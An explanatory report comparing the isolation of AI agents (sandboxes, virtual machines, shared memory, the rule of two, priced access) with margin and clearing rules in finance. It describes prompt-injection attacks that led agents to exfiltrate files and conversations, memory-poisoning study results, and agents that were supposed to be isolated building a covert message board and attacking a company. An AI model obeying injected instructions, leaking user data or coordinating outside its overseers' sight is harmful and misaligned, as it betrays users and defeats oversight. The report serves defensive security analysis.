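When Claude writes code in the chat service claude.ai, the code runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Files last only as long as the session. A failure there can do very little damage, but Claude can't open files on the user's computer or continue a project from one day to the next.

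Claude Code runs on the programmer's own computer because it has to change and test real projects. Its sandbox lets Claude read files and change those in the project folder, but blocks network connections unless the user allows them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why the sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. A hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys if the network were open, or break out of the sandbox and then reach the network if its access to files were unrestricted.

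Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge programming commands. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The code can reach only a folder the user picks and Claude's own settings folder, and the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. A folder can be read-only, or allow changes but not deletions.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
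|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | Temporary container on a server | Sandbox on the user's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| What a failure can damage | Files from that session | The project folder | The chosen folder |
| What the agent can do | Run code and produce files | Change and test a real project | Work on real documents with little supervision |
| Main cost | No lasting workspace | A user who understands commands | A slower start and less visibility for security staff |

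At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the software that runs the agent out of the machine and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the fault. It also moved out the tools that users install on their own computers, partly because some of them have to work with local databases. A firm that relies on the virtual machine therefore has to assess those tools separately, as it would any other software.

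### Permission prompts and tired users

Before Claude Code had a sandbox, it asked the user to approve every change, command and network connection. Users approved 93% of these prompts, which may only mean that most of the requests were harmless. Anthropic also saw users become less attentive as the prompts piled up, and this approval fatigue was a clearer warning than the approval rate.

The sandbox cut the number of permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Someone who used to see 100 prompts a day would now see 16, and might be more likely to read them. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for the sandbox's effect on harm, so the drop in prompts shows that the sandbox is more convenient but only suggests that it improves oversight.

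Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt Claude more often while it works. This supervision depends on users noticing that something has gone wrong, which gets harder as the agent's commands get more complicated or several agents run at once. Anthropic has built an automatic mode in which an AI classifier approves commands in the user's place. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude oversteps its instructions.

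An approval prompt can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a downloaded project run code on the user's computer before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic fixed them by having Claude Code read the project's settings only after the user agrees.

### Data that left through an approved address

A common way to limit an agent's network access is an allowlist, a list of the internet addresses it may contact. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it. An outside researcher showed that this access was enough to steal files.

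The attack began with a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key to the same service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The network filter let the files through because the service was on its list of allowed destinations. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had worked perfectly even though the data was exfiltrated.

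Allowing a destination gives the agent every function the destination offers. If the firm with 25 tasks lets an agent download a supplier's catalogue from a file-sharing site, the agent may also be able to upload customer records to a stranger's account there. Anthropic now runs a second filter inside the virtual machine, which accepts only requests that carry that machine's session token. This works because the filter checks which account a request belongs to, while an ordinary allowlist checks only the address.

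Commands can also have unexpected functions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an earlier flaw in Claude Code that let Claude run a certain command without asking the user. The command checks whether a server is online, but it first looks up the server's address, and an attacker could hide stolen data in that lookup.

Strict allowlists also block useful work. McKerchar points out in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that an agent can't research a topic or try a new service if someone has to approve every address first. McKerchar works for Sophos, a security company that sells network controls.

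### Memory that outlasts the sandbox

When claude.ai's temporary container disappears, anything an attacker planted in its files disappears too, but an agent's memory lasts longer. In one attack Christodorescu and colleagues describe, a hostile web page or document planted an instruction in the stored memories of ChatGPT's Mac app, which then kept sending the user's conversations to the attacker. The eventual fix restricted the addresses ChatGPT could contact, which made data harder to steal but didn't prevent attackers from planting false memories.

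*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one planted instruction can spread. Agents worked through series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in a simulated environment. Each task began in a fresh session, connected to earlier ones only by a memory system. The researchers hid an instruction in something the agent read during the first task, then counted the later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. They also tried a tuned attack, whose wording a second AI model had improved through practice runs.

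| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the plain attack | Later tasks that carried it out | Later tasks that carried out the tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 8% | 9% |

Four of the systems stored the plain attack almost every time, so they differed mainly in what they retrieved later. In one inspected run, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned short facts that left it out. Mem0 stored the attack only 61% of the time, perhaps because it extracts facts from each session and discards the rest.

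The attack was weaker when memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. No system then carried it out in more than about 5% of later tasks, and Letta never did. But with Memora the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs, and an attacker who wants one fraudulent payment needs only one success.

When the researchers mixed the four kinds of work, the attack also affected tasks outside its target area in four of the five systems. The firm's 25 separate logins would therefore not stop a hostile supplier email from influencing a refund if both tasks used the same memory. They would still limit the damage, because the refund agent could misuse only its own access.

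*AgentCanary* (2026) reports that most agents rarely examine stored memories as cautiously as new material from outside, although Claude Opus 4.6 was much more resistant.

### Wrong answers without an attacker

Shared memory can also cause mistakes even when everyone using it is honest. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital agent that several people ask to count last year's patients. The first user means the calendar year and gets the correct answer, 0. The second explains that "last year" means the past 12 months and correctly gets 2. The agent saves this explanation. When a third user asks about the calendar year, the agent answers 2 without saying that it used someone else's definition.

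The researchers tested this with GPT-4o, now an old model, on two sets of medical records and a simulated workplace chat. One user's harmless preference spoiled 57% to 71% of later answers to related questions. The researchers chose preferences and questions likely to clash, and dropped any question the agent got wrong without the shared memory, so the error rate in an ordinary office would probably be much lower.

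A language model then removed personal preferences from each record before it was saved. The error rate fell from 57% to 6% in the workplace chat, but only from 71% to 33% in one set of medical records. The medical agent also saved program code for later tasks to reuse, and a preference can survive in that code after the model removes it from the surrounding text.

A separate memory for each user would prevent these errors, but the agent would also lose useful lessons, such as a supplier's odd billing format. The firm could share supplier facts that someone has checked and keep each user's definitions and preferences separate. This separation would have to cover every place where agents can leave notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and switched off their memory tool. Some agents passed the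 goals on through shared files.

### Messages between agents

Agents can also spread a failure by talking to each other. Another agent may forward a message, summarise it or save it in shared memory. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that this can turn one agent's failure into a failure of the whole system. This can happen even if each agent has its own sandbox and stays within its own permissions.

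Summaries may not reliably stop harmful content from influencing later agents. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, a 2026 study of toxic conversations, found that summaries that passed a standard toxicity check still made later agents more likely to give toxic replies. Having a sub-agent read untrusted material and return only structured facts is safer, but Anthropic warns that the main agent may trust those facts too much because they come from its own sub-agent.

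An agent's reports can also reach agents they weren't meant for. After the exercise in which an emailed prompt led Claude to steal an employee's credentials, Anthropic's staff posted the prompt in an internal chat to discuss it, and someone then pointed out that other agents read the chat.

People may notice a failure too late to stop it at its source. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a smart-home service in which a planning agent gave a household assistant a schedule with one bad entry. When an alarm went off 15 seconds after the assistant started work, the entry had typically affected 15 of 81 tasks, and the assistant had sent 7 wrong commands to a lamp.

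Blocking the planner's output at that point still let 13 more wrong commands through, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Blocking every device stopped them, but it also stopped a separate automation agent that had never used the schedule. Airlock, the researchers' own system, records which agents have read what. It blocked the assistant's lamp commands and left the automation agent alone.

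Shutting down the assistant would have worked just as well for the lamp and the automation agent. Airlock's narrower setting kept the assistant available, but about 33 of its answers were based on the bad schedule. The record of who read what was more useful when the alarm came early, because some of the assistant's later answers were still correct. It works only if all messages pass through the monitoring software and someone or something raises the alarm.

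A shared service can undo isolation on a much larger scale. In July 2026, OpenAI tested thousands of agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about 1,200 of them used a shared software store as a message board, and about 700 attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Zhan and colleagues add that OpenAI had already halted the experiments and wiped the store once, but newly started agents built another board within two days.

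### Activity that security staff cannot see

Many firms run security software that monitors their computers for suspicious programs, files and connections. Companies considering Cowork asked Anthropic why this software couldn't monitor what Claude was doing. The virtual machine that confined Claude also blocked the security software from inspecting activity inside it, so the software detected only one large program running.

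Administrators can retrieve Cowork's activity logs afterwards, but an attacker may have finished by then. McKerchar lists containers and temporary virtual machines as common blind spots and recommends installing security software wherever agents run. Installing it adds work for the firm, and the software recognises dangerous commands better than mistaken ones. A single valid request deleted PocketOS's database, and nothing about the request suggested an attack.

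OpenAI recommends combining several records. The computer's logs show what ran, the gateway's logs show which actions the agent attempted and under what authority, and the harness's records can help explain why. A firm that gives each of 25 tasks its own virtual machine should arrange to combine these records first, so that it doesn't have to search 25 places after an incident.

### The rule of two

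If a firm can't reliably prevent prompt injection, it can make sure that a hijacked agent lacks something the attacker needs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- The agent processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent working without supervision may have at most two of these in one session, which is a stretch of work with a single context (the text the model can see). An agent that needs all three must start a new session with an empty context or have a person or another reliable check approve its actions.

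The firm's invoice agent has all three, because it reads suppliers' emails, looks up accounts and makes payments. The firm could limit it to invoices from trusted suppliers, though a thief might take over a trusted supplier's email. The firm could also remove the agent's access to the accounts, which would make it nearly useless, or have a person approve each payment.

The rule therefore blocks much legitimate work. Without supervision, an email assistant can't read messages from strangers, search its owner's inbox and also send replies. A travel assistant can't compare hotels on the open web and then book one with its owner's card unless the owner confirms. Meta concedes that the rule fits badly with background work, where stopping for approval is disruptive or ineffective. McKerchar argues that the agents people most want have all three properties. Requiring approval for all of them would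 bring back the fatigue that Anthropic found. OpenAI also warns that controls which make ordinary work difficult can push employees towards less supervised tools.

Some jobs can be split so that an agent researches a topic on the internet, then permanently loses its outside connection before it opens the firm's private files. This is much like Silverlock's Trust Ratchet, and it suits jobs that end in a report better than those that end in a payment.

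The rule also doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, as Meta acknowledges. PocketOS's agent had access to a sensitive system and could change it, but no hostile text was involved, so the agent could have deleted the database without breaking the rule.

Shared memory creates another gap, because the rule applies to one session at a time. One session could read a hostile web page and save a note about it, and a later session with access to accounts and payments could load that note. Neither session counts as having all three properties unless the firm treats the note as untrusted input. The firm should treat any memory whose source it can't trace the same way.

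### Eight machines and 28 pairs

When the main worry is that one task will crash or overload a machine, a firm can isolate its tasks without giving each its own machine. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains how, using an example of eight machines that serve many customers. Suppose one customer sends a request that crashes any machine that handles it. If every machine serves every customer, the request moves to the next machine after each crash and can bring down all eight.

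AWS could divide the machines into four fixed pairs and assign each customer to one pair. The bad request would then crash two machines, and the quarter of customers assigned to them would lose service.

In shuffle sharding, the pairs overlap. Eight machines can form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, and AWS spreads its customers over all 28. The bad request still crashes two machines, but only 1 in 28 customers depends on exactly those two. Another 12 in 28 lose one machine and can use the other.

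| Arrangement | Customers who lose both machines | Customers who lose one | Customers who lose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed pairs | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| All 28 pairs | 3.6% | 42.9% | 53.6% |

(An older AWS post, AWS's *Shuffle Sharding*, gives 56 pairs because it counts each pair twice, once in each order.)

The firm loses a quarter of its machines either way. Shuffle sharding spreads the loss across customers so that most can keep working, if their software tries the second machine when the first fails and the surviving machines have capacity for the extra work.

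The numbers improve quickly with more machines. AWS developed the method for Route 53, its internet address lookup service, which attackers often try to flood with traffic. Route 53 has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain. That allows about 730 billion combinations, enough for AWS to ensure that no two domains share more than two servers.

The firm with 25 tasks could give each task a different pair of its eight machines, since there are 28 possible pairs. If a runaway software test crashed both of its machines, each of the other 24 tasks would still have at least one working machine. If the machines were instead split into four fixed pairs, five or six other tasks would stop along with the test.

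Retrying is riskier for agents than for address lookups, which do no harm when repeated. If a machine crashes just after an agent sends a payment, the agent might send it again from a second machine. The accounts system would have to recognise the duplicate.

Overlapping pairs also expose more customers to data theft. If the bad customer breaks into its two machines and copies the data there, everyone who uses either machine is exposed, which is 13 in 28 customers, or about 46%, compared with 25% under fixed pairs. For tasks that handle customer records, the firm would be better off with fixed pairs or a separate virtual machine for each task.

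## Isolated, cross and portfolio margin in finance

Traders' bets can share money much as agents' tasks can, and exchanges have detailed rules for what happens when that money runs out. An open position is a trader's current bet on a price, and it gains or loses value as the price moves. Margin is the collateral the trader must post to cover possible losses on open positions. If a position uses up its collateral, the exchange closes the position.

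### Two positions with $50 each

Isolated margin gives each position its own collateral, while cross margin shares collateral among several positions. Hyperliquid's *Margining* describes both options on its cryptocurrency exchange. Cross margin is the default because it makes the fullest use of a trader's collateral, and profit on one position can support new ones. Isolated margin confines profit and collateral to a single position, so the exchange can close that position without affecting the others. Hyperliquid allows only isolated margin for some assets.

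Suppose a trader has two positions with $50 of collateral each. The first would lose $80 if kept open, and the second gains $70. Under isolated margin, the exchange closes the first position once it has lost $50. Under cross margin, the trader keeps both positions and has $100 − $80 + $70 = $90. This example ignores the maintenance margin, the level at which exchanges usually close a position before its collateral is gone.

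The trader with isolated margin has more money at this point, $120, because the loss stopped at $50. But that trader gains nothing if the first position's price recovers. If the trader held the two positions to offset each other, the remaining one could now lose money with nothing to balance it.

Now suppose the positions lose $80 and $30. Under isolated margin, the exchange closes the first position and the trader still has $20 in the second. Under cross margin, the combined loss of $110 exceeds the $100 of collateral, so the exchange closes both positions and the trader has nothing.

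These results assume that the exchange can close a position as soon as its collateral runs out. If the price jumps past that point, someone other than the trader may have to cover the rest of the loss. With isolated margin, the first position's $80 loss leaves $30 uncovered, because the exchange can't use the $20 that remains in the second. With cross margin, it can use that $20 and only $10 is uncovered, so isolation protects the trader's second position partly at other people's expense.

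### Collateral for the joint loss

Cross margin lets positions share collateral, but the exchange may still require $50 per position. Portfolio margin bases the total requirement on the loss a model predicts for all the positions together. According to FINRA's *Portfolio Margin and Intraday Trading*, American brokers may use this method for certain investors if they monitor how each portfolio would fare across a range of market movements. In a simple version, the broker revalues every position under each movement, adds up the gains and losses, and requires enough collateral to cover the largest net loss.

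A statistical version shows where the saving comes from. Suppose $50 is twice the standard deviation of each position's gains and losses. If the two positions have a correlation of ρ, the same level of safety for both together requires

$50 × √(2 + 2ρ).

This comes to $100 if they always move together, about $71 if they are unrelated, and about $32 if they usually move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.8. The calculation is close to the one for a pooled budget's reserve, except that one position's gain can offset another's loss, so two positions can need less collateral together than either would alone.

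| | Isolated margin | Cross margin | Portfolio margin, correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral posted | $50 for each position | $100 for both | About $32 for both |
| First loses $80, second gains $70 | First closed, $120 left | Both open, $90 left | Both open, about $22 left |
| Positions lose $80 and $30 | First closed, $20 left | Both closed, nothing left | Both closed, nothing left |
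| Uncovered loss in the second case if prices jump | $30 | $10 | About $78 |

Portfolio margin frees $68 for other uses, but it relies on the two positions continuing to offset each other. When they fall together, far more of the loss is uncovered than under either of the other methods. Even when they do offset each other, if the $80 loss arrives an hour before the $70 gain, the broker may close both positions before the gain comes.

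### Netting lost when clearing is split

Offsets also depend on where the positions are held. A clearing house acts as the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so if one side of a trade fails to pay, the other still gets its money. It also nets each member's trades, so that gains cancel losses and only the difference counts, but it can net only the trades it handles.

Duffie and Zhu showed in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* (2011) that a new clearing house can increase counterparty risk by separating trades that used to offset each other. An early draft, Duffie and Zhu (2009), gives an example with two dealers. Dealer A would lose $100 million on credit default swaps (contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults) if Dealer B failed. Dealer B would lose $150 million on interest-rate swaps if A failed. If these positions are netted, the most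 either dealer could lose is $50 million. If the dealers move only their credit swaps to a clearing house, they lose that offset and B could lose the full $150 million.

A clearing house also creates offsets that pairs of dealers can't. If B owes A $100 million, C owes B the same and A owes C the same, a clearing house can cancel all three debts. These offsets may be worth more or less than the ones dealers can make in pairs.

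Duffie and Zhu's basic model has N dealers and K kinds of contract, all equally risky and independent of one another. If σ is the standard deviation of one dealer's exposure to another in one kind of contract, a dealer's average total exposure without a clearing house is

(N − 1)σ√(K/2π).

If a clearing house takes over one kind of contract, the average becomes

(N − 1)σ√((K − 1)/2π) + σ√((N − 1)/2π).

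The first term covers the contracts that dealers still net in pairs, and the second is the dealer's exposure to the clearing house. The new arrangement reduces exposure only if K is less than N²/(4(N − 1)). That requires at least 7 dealers for two kinds of contract and at least 15 for four. The published paper adds that separate clearing houses for different kinds of contract always leave dealers with more exposure than one clearing house for all those kinds.

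Cont and Kokholm (2012), in *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives*, replied that the case against a new clearing house rested on unrealistic assumptions. With market data from 2010 and Duffie and Zhu's assumptions, a clearing house for credit swaps would need 461 members before it reduced exposure. If credit swaps are three times as risky per dollar as other contracts, the number falls to 54. If the contract types also have a correlation of 0.1, it falls to 17. Positive correlation favours the clearing house because it weakens the offsets between contract types that dealers lose when they clear credit swaps centrally.

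Cont and Kokholm themselves estimated from market prices that credit swaps were about 2.5 times as risky as interest-rate swaps, a little below the figure of three. They then simulated a market of 20 dealers, with no correlation between kinds of contract.

| Contracts cleared | Total expected exposure, as a share of exposure with no clearing house |
|---|---|
| Credit swaps only | 102% |
| Interest-rate swaps only | 74% |
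| Both, in two clearing houses | 64% |
| Both, in one clearing house | 56% |

The reply therefore contradicts the earlier conclusion about whether clearing is worthwhile, finding that it was in most of these arrangements, but supports the conclusion that a single clearing house nets the most. Cont and Kokholm did not conclude that everyone should use one, because it would be harder to run and would concentrate risk in a single institution. Average exposure doesn't measure the damage that institution's failure would cause.

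The effect of central clearing also depends on the pattern of trading. Garratt and Zimmerman (2015), in *Does Central Clearing Reduce Counterparty Risk in Realistic Financial Networks?*, studied markets in which a few large dealers handle much of the trade. In one common model of such markets, clearing a single kind of contract always raised average exposure, although it could make exposure less variable. In another, clearing helped once the market was large enough. A cautious dealer might accept higher average exposure in return for fewer extreme outcomes. The same trade-off is a reason to isolate some agent tasks even when pooling them would be cheaper.

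### Treasuries and futures at two clearing houses

A current programme restores some of the offsets lost when a trader's positions are split between two American clearing houses. The Fixed Income Clearing Corporation (FICC) clears trades in Treasury securities, which are US government debt. CME clears futures, including contracts to buy or sell Treasuries later at a price fixed today. A trader who owns Treasuries and has sold Treasury futures usually gains on one position when the other loses, but unless the clearing houses coordinate, each sets its collateral requirement without counting the position held at the other.

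CME and FICC have offered cross-margining to firms trading on their own account since 2004. They extended it to those firms' customers on 30 April 2026, after regulators granted exemptions from rules that keep securities and futures separate. CME Group's *CME-FICC Cross-Margin Program* advertises margin savings of up to 80% on eligible positions and a total reduction of more than $1 billion a day. These are the operator's own figures, and the 80% is a maximum, not an average.

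The CFTC's *Order Providing Exemptive Relief to Facilitate Cross-Margining of Customer Positions* (2026), from the US futures regulator, gives an example of the savings from cross-margining. Margined separately, the positions would require $174 million at CME and $169.24 million at FICC, or $343.24 million in total. For the combined portfolio, CME's model calculates a saving of 81.1% and FICC's calculates 80%. Both apply the lower figure, which reduces the total to $68.648 million.

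CME Group's *CME-FICC Customer Cross-Margin Arrangement* (2026) sets out further safeguards. The programme covers only listed interest-rate futures and Treasury notes and bonds with more than a year left to run. The customer's collateral stays in a segregated futures account, apart from the money of the clearing member, the firm that gives the customer access to both clearing houses. A customer who uses two clearing members gets no offset between them. Customers also give up the usual protections for securities customers, because the law treats their Treasuries in the programme as futures customers' property if the clearing member goes bankrupt.

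Pooling more positions does not always reduce the collateral required. The joint calculation assumes a longer period of risk, so a futures position that offsets nothing may need more collateral inside the programme than outside it. CME Group recommends including only the futures that offset a customer's Treasuries.

Wider sharing may also prevent forced sales. The CFTC's order cites a 2021 report by the Group of Thirty, an international body of senior figures in finance, on traders who own Treasuries and have sold futures against them. A sudden demand for more collateral on the futures alone can force such a trader to sell the Treasuries, even if the two positions together have lost little. Selling in a falling market can then hurt traders with no part in the original position.

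However, the programme is hard to run. Clearing members need two registrations and must follow two sets of regulations. They are also unsure how close-outs, the winding up of a defaulter's positions, would work, according to *Clearers face heavy lift on CME-FICC cross-margin service* (Pielichata, 2026).

Treasury clearing is also about to be split between two clearing houses. FICC was the only one active in this market when the CFTC issued its order in April. CME Group (2026) announced that its own Treasury clearing house would open on 7 December 2026. Pielichata (2026) reports in *CME aims to offer client UST cross-margining internally in 2027* that CME also wants to offer customers in-house cross-margining next year, with more products than the joint programme. A customer who keeps everything at CME could then offset Treasuries against futures there. But Duffie and Zhu's argument implies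 that a customer who divides Treasury trades between CME and FICC could lose offsets among the Treasuries themselves.

### Losses larger than the collateral

Clearing houses require enough collateral to cover most but not all losses. The CFTC's *Protection of Cleared Swaps Customer Contracts and Collateral* (2012) describes a standard of at least 99% of the losses a portfolio might suffer in the time it takes to sell it, generally one to ten days. If a member fails and its losses exceed its collateral, the clearing house draws on other money in an order set by its rules. It often starts with the failed member's contribution to a default fund, then some of its own capital, then the other members' contributions. Members cannot use one another's collateral, but they share the losses that reach the default fund.

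Many cryptocurrency exchanges have an insurance fund, with a harsher rule called auto-deleveraging as a backup. Campbell, Hey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* that the exchange closes winning positions on the other side of the market when a losing trader's money has run out and nobody will take over the losing position at a price that keeps the exchange solvent. In the two-position example, the exchange might close the position that had gained $70. The trader would keep that gain but would no longer have a position to offset any further losses on the first.

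Several exchanges did this on 10–11 October 2025, when a market-wide shock exhausted their insurance funds. Chitra (2026) reports in *Autodeleveraging* that Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, and estimates that winning traders gave up between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more profit than the exchange needed to cover its shortfall.

That estimate depends on how one models the mechanism. Chitra treats it as taking money from winners, while Campbell and colleagues point out that exchanges reduce positions instead, and that a trader whose position closes at a fair price loses no money at that moment. They also cite an analysis of Hyperliquid's records by Jia and colleagues, which found that the exchange had closed bets on falling prices when prices were relatively low. Some of those traders may therefore have come out ahead, though they all lost the choice of when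 to close their positions.

How an exchange chooses whose positions to close also matters. Most exchanges rank profitable traders by percentage profit multiplied by leverage (the size of a position relative to the trader's own money) and close the highest-ranked positions first. Campbell and colleagues prove that, for a single asset with isolated margin, an exchange minimizes its risk by trimming the most leveraged positions until their leverage is equal.

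Suppose three traders have $100 each and winning positions of $1,000, $600 and $200, and the exchange has to close $600 worth. It should close $500 of the first trader's position and $100 of the second's, leaving each with a $500 position, five times their own money. A queue starting with the first trader would take all $600 from that trader and leave the second with a position six times their own money. When traders hold several assets under cross margin, the rule also has to count positions that offset each other, so that a trader with well-balanced positions gives up less.

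Exchanges without a usable rule have to improvise. When nickel prices soared in March 2022, the London Metal Exchange suspended trading and cancelled trades already made. Campbell and colleagues write that legal challenges followed and that market confidence suffered lasting damage. But Chitra warns that a known rule may encourage traders to take bigger risks if they expect others to cover their losses.

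### One account with separate claims

In its 2012 rule for swaps, the CFTC chose an arrangement between isolation and pooling, called "legally segregated, operationally commingled". A clearing member puts its customers' collateral into one account, but the member and the clearing house record how much belongs to each customer. The clearing house can't use one customer's share to cover another's loss.

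Suppose three customers of one clearing member have $100 of collateral each. One loses $220 and can't pay, so the clearing member fails. The clearing house takes that customer's $100 and has to find another $120.

| Arrangement | Where the collateral is | Amount taken from the other two customers |
|---|---|---|
| Older futures model | One account | Up to $120, even before the default fund pays |
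| Legal segregation with recourse | One account with individual records | Nothing, unless the default fund runs out |
| Legally segregated, operationally commingled | One account with individual records | Nothing |
| Physical segregation | Three accounts | Nothing |

Physically separate accounts cost more to run but would give customers essentially the same protection. US bankruptcy law requires customers of a failed clearing member to share any shortage in proportion to their claims, however the member arranged the accounts. If someone steals $90 of the three customers' $300, each customer gets back 70% of what they are owed. But the individual records show the clearing house each day who holds what, so it can move the unaffected customers to another firm faster.

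The protection also has a cost. One clearing house estimated that it would need 60% more collateral from each customer if it could no longer use other customers' money in a default. It gave this estimate while regulators were still choosing a model, and several clearing houses and clearing members were arguing that stronger protection would cost more than it was worth.

### Caps, correlation and loss sharing for agents

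The finance papers and rules cited here deal with traders, so the comparison with AI agents is this report's own. The comparison works best for money and compute.

Separate task budgets resemble isolated margin, and an open pool resembles cross margin. The capped pool for the firm's 25 tasks is closer to the commingled account with individual records, since each unfinished task has a protected share of $42 although the money is all in one place. The capped pool is more flexible, because a task can also borrow money that no other task has a claim to. In both, the individual records protect against overspending but not theft, so anyone who steals the credential for the pool's account can take every task's share.

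A single model call can use more than the task's remaining budget, just as a price can jump past the point at which a position would be closed. This happened to one of Ye and Tan's research agents. The firm's general reserve then covers the excess, as a clearing house's default fund covers losses beyond a defaulting member's margin.

Correlation is a problem in both settings, but traders have more data for estimating it. They have years of prices, whereas a firm may have run its agents for only a few months. A change to the underlying model could also make tasks that used to fail separately all fail at once. The firm could borrow CME and FICC's safeguard by estimating its reserve in two independent ways and using the larger result. If the estimates were $1,200 and $1,721, it would hold $1,721 in reserve.

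The firm should also decide in advance which funds will cover a task's overspending. A sensible order would be the failing task's own share, then the general reserve, then money returned by finished tasks. After that, the firm would need a manager's approval to take the protected share of a task that was going well. Taking that share is the closest equivalent to closing a winning position.

Campbell and colleagues' method of trimming the largest positions would be a poor way to choose which tasks lose funding. A trader who sells half of a position still holds the other half, but a half-finished software test may be worthless. If the firm has to recover $50, it may do better to stop one unimportant task that has just begun than to take $10 from each of five tasks and leave all of them unfinished.

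### Harms that cannot be netted or sold

Cross margin works because the gains and losses belong to the same trader and are both in dollars, so a $70 gain covers most of an $80 loss. If an agent handles 24 refunds correctly and then leaks the customer list during its 25th task, the refunds do not repair the harm. The firm benefits from the refunds, while its customers suffer from the leak. If the firm let good work offset harm, its most productive agents would appear to need the fewest restrictions, although their access could do just as much damage.

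Duffie and Zhu's lesson reverses when the shared resource is a credential. Splitting trades between clearing houses raises exposure because some offsets disappear, but harms done through a login don't offset each other, so splitting one broad login into 25 narrow ones loses no offsets. The firm may still lose useful strategies that span tasks, but that loss doesn't increase the damage.

An exchange can also stop a loss by closing the position. The trader bears the loss up to that point, and somebody else takes on the remaining risk. A firm can similarly stop a runaway task, but it can't undo a leak. After the Drift thefts, Cloudflare couldn't retrieve its customers' support cases, and no buyer could take over the remaining risk. A rule that revokes an agent's access after a set amount of damage will therefore act too late to protect confidential data, however low that limit is.

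The third difference is that clearing houses value positions at least once a day, usually at market prices, and demand payment from members whose positions have lost value. A stolen medical record or a false entry in shared memory has no market price, and the firm may not know the loss has happened. A clearing house can check whether its collateral covered 99% of past losses, but a firm with no record of the size of its leaks can't make the same check.

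Margin also works partly because traders put up their own money. An agent has no money of its own, so the prospect of losing its budget may not make it careful, as it might a trader. The firm could charge overspending to the department that started the task, which would give its staff a reason to set sensible limits. Charging for access to customer records would be harder, because a permission budget needs a price for each kind of access and no market sets one.

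## Charging agents for the authority they hold

An organisation can set its own prices for access, even to customer records. Several designs let a person or agent keep a little access for free and pay for more from a limited budget. A firm using such a design doesn't have to choose between a narrow credential for each task and one broad credential for all tasks.

### Risk tokens for secrets and hospital records

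In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US Defense Department, proposed rebuilding the system for classifying secrets. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the group objected that the existing system tried to minimise risk. JASON wanted officials to decide how many secret documents the country could tolerate losing each year, then share information up to that limit.

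JASON's plan charged tokens for each access. In *Trading in Risk*, Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007) explain that one token represented the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on screen for a day. The Washington Times (2004) reported that JASON considered a paper copy riskier than a single viewing on a secure terminal, so a paper copy would require more tokens. Limiting the supply of tokens would limit the total expected harm, even if nobody could predict who would need which document.

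Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, added two boundaries. Access below the lower one is free, the system refuses access above the upper one, and people may have to pay for access between them. Molloy and colleagues then proposed letting employees trade tokens. In their simulations, a market balanced benefit and harm better than fixed allocations did, but they invented the data because they had no real figures on leaks.

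*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) applies pricing to role-based access, in which a person's job determines their permissions. It cites research on Norwegian hospitals where 74% of staff could override a refusal of access. Staff used overrides so often that nobody could check them all.

Under the alternative proposed by Salim and colleagues, an intern might get 200 units a week, enough for 20 routine tasks at 10 units each. A task outside the intern's role takes 35 units, five times the usual 7. The intern can respond to an emergency without waiting for an administrator, but doesn't have enough units to copy the whole database. If someone's budget runs out early, auditors know whom to check first. Salim and colleagues didn't test the scheme on real staff, and wondered whether people would avoid necessary work to save units or waste leftover units before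 they expired.

### A baseline, an envelope and a ceiling

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues adapted these ideas to AI agents in a proposal they call elastic least privilege. It sets three limits on an agent's access:

- The baseline is the access the agent always has, at no cost.
- The envelope is the most it can obtain unless its owner changes the policy.
- The ceiling rules out certain operations and combinations of access at any price. The organisation's security staff set it.

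In their example, a programmer's agent works with 50 code repositories on GitHub, 48 of them private. Its baseline lets it read bug reports in the two public ones. Its envelope includes reading and changing the code in all 50. The ceiling prohibits deletion, administrative changes and the combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel, which the rule of two forbids.

The ceiling depends on everything the agent has had access to since its session began. An agent that reads private code and then gives up its access still has the code in its context, so it can't publish anything. This rule also blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner approves an exception or a trusted process cleans the code first.

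### The price of a minute's access

The agent's planner, usually a language model, chooses its actions and requests any extra access it needs. A separate program, the issuer, calculates the price and grants or refuses the request. Each piece of extra access has a power w, which in the example is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The agent's total cost per minute is

s × the sum of (h × w) over all the extra access it holds.

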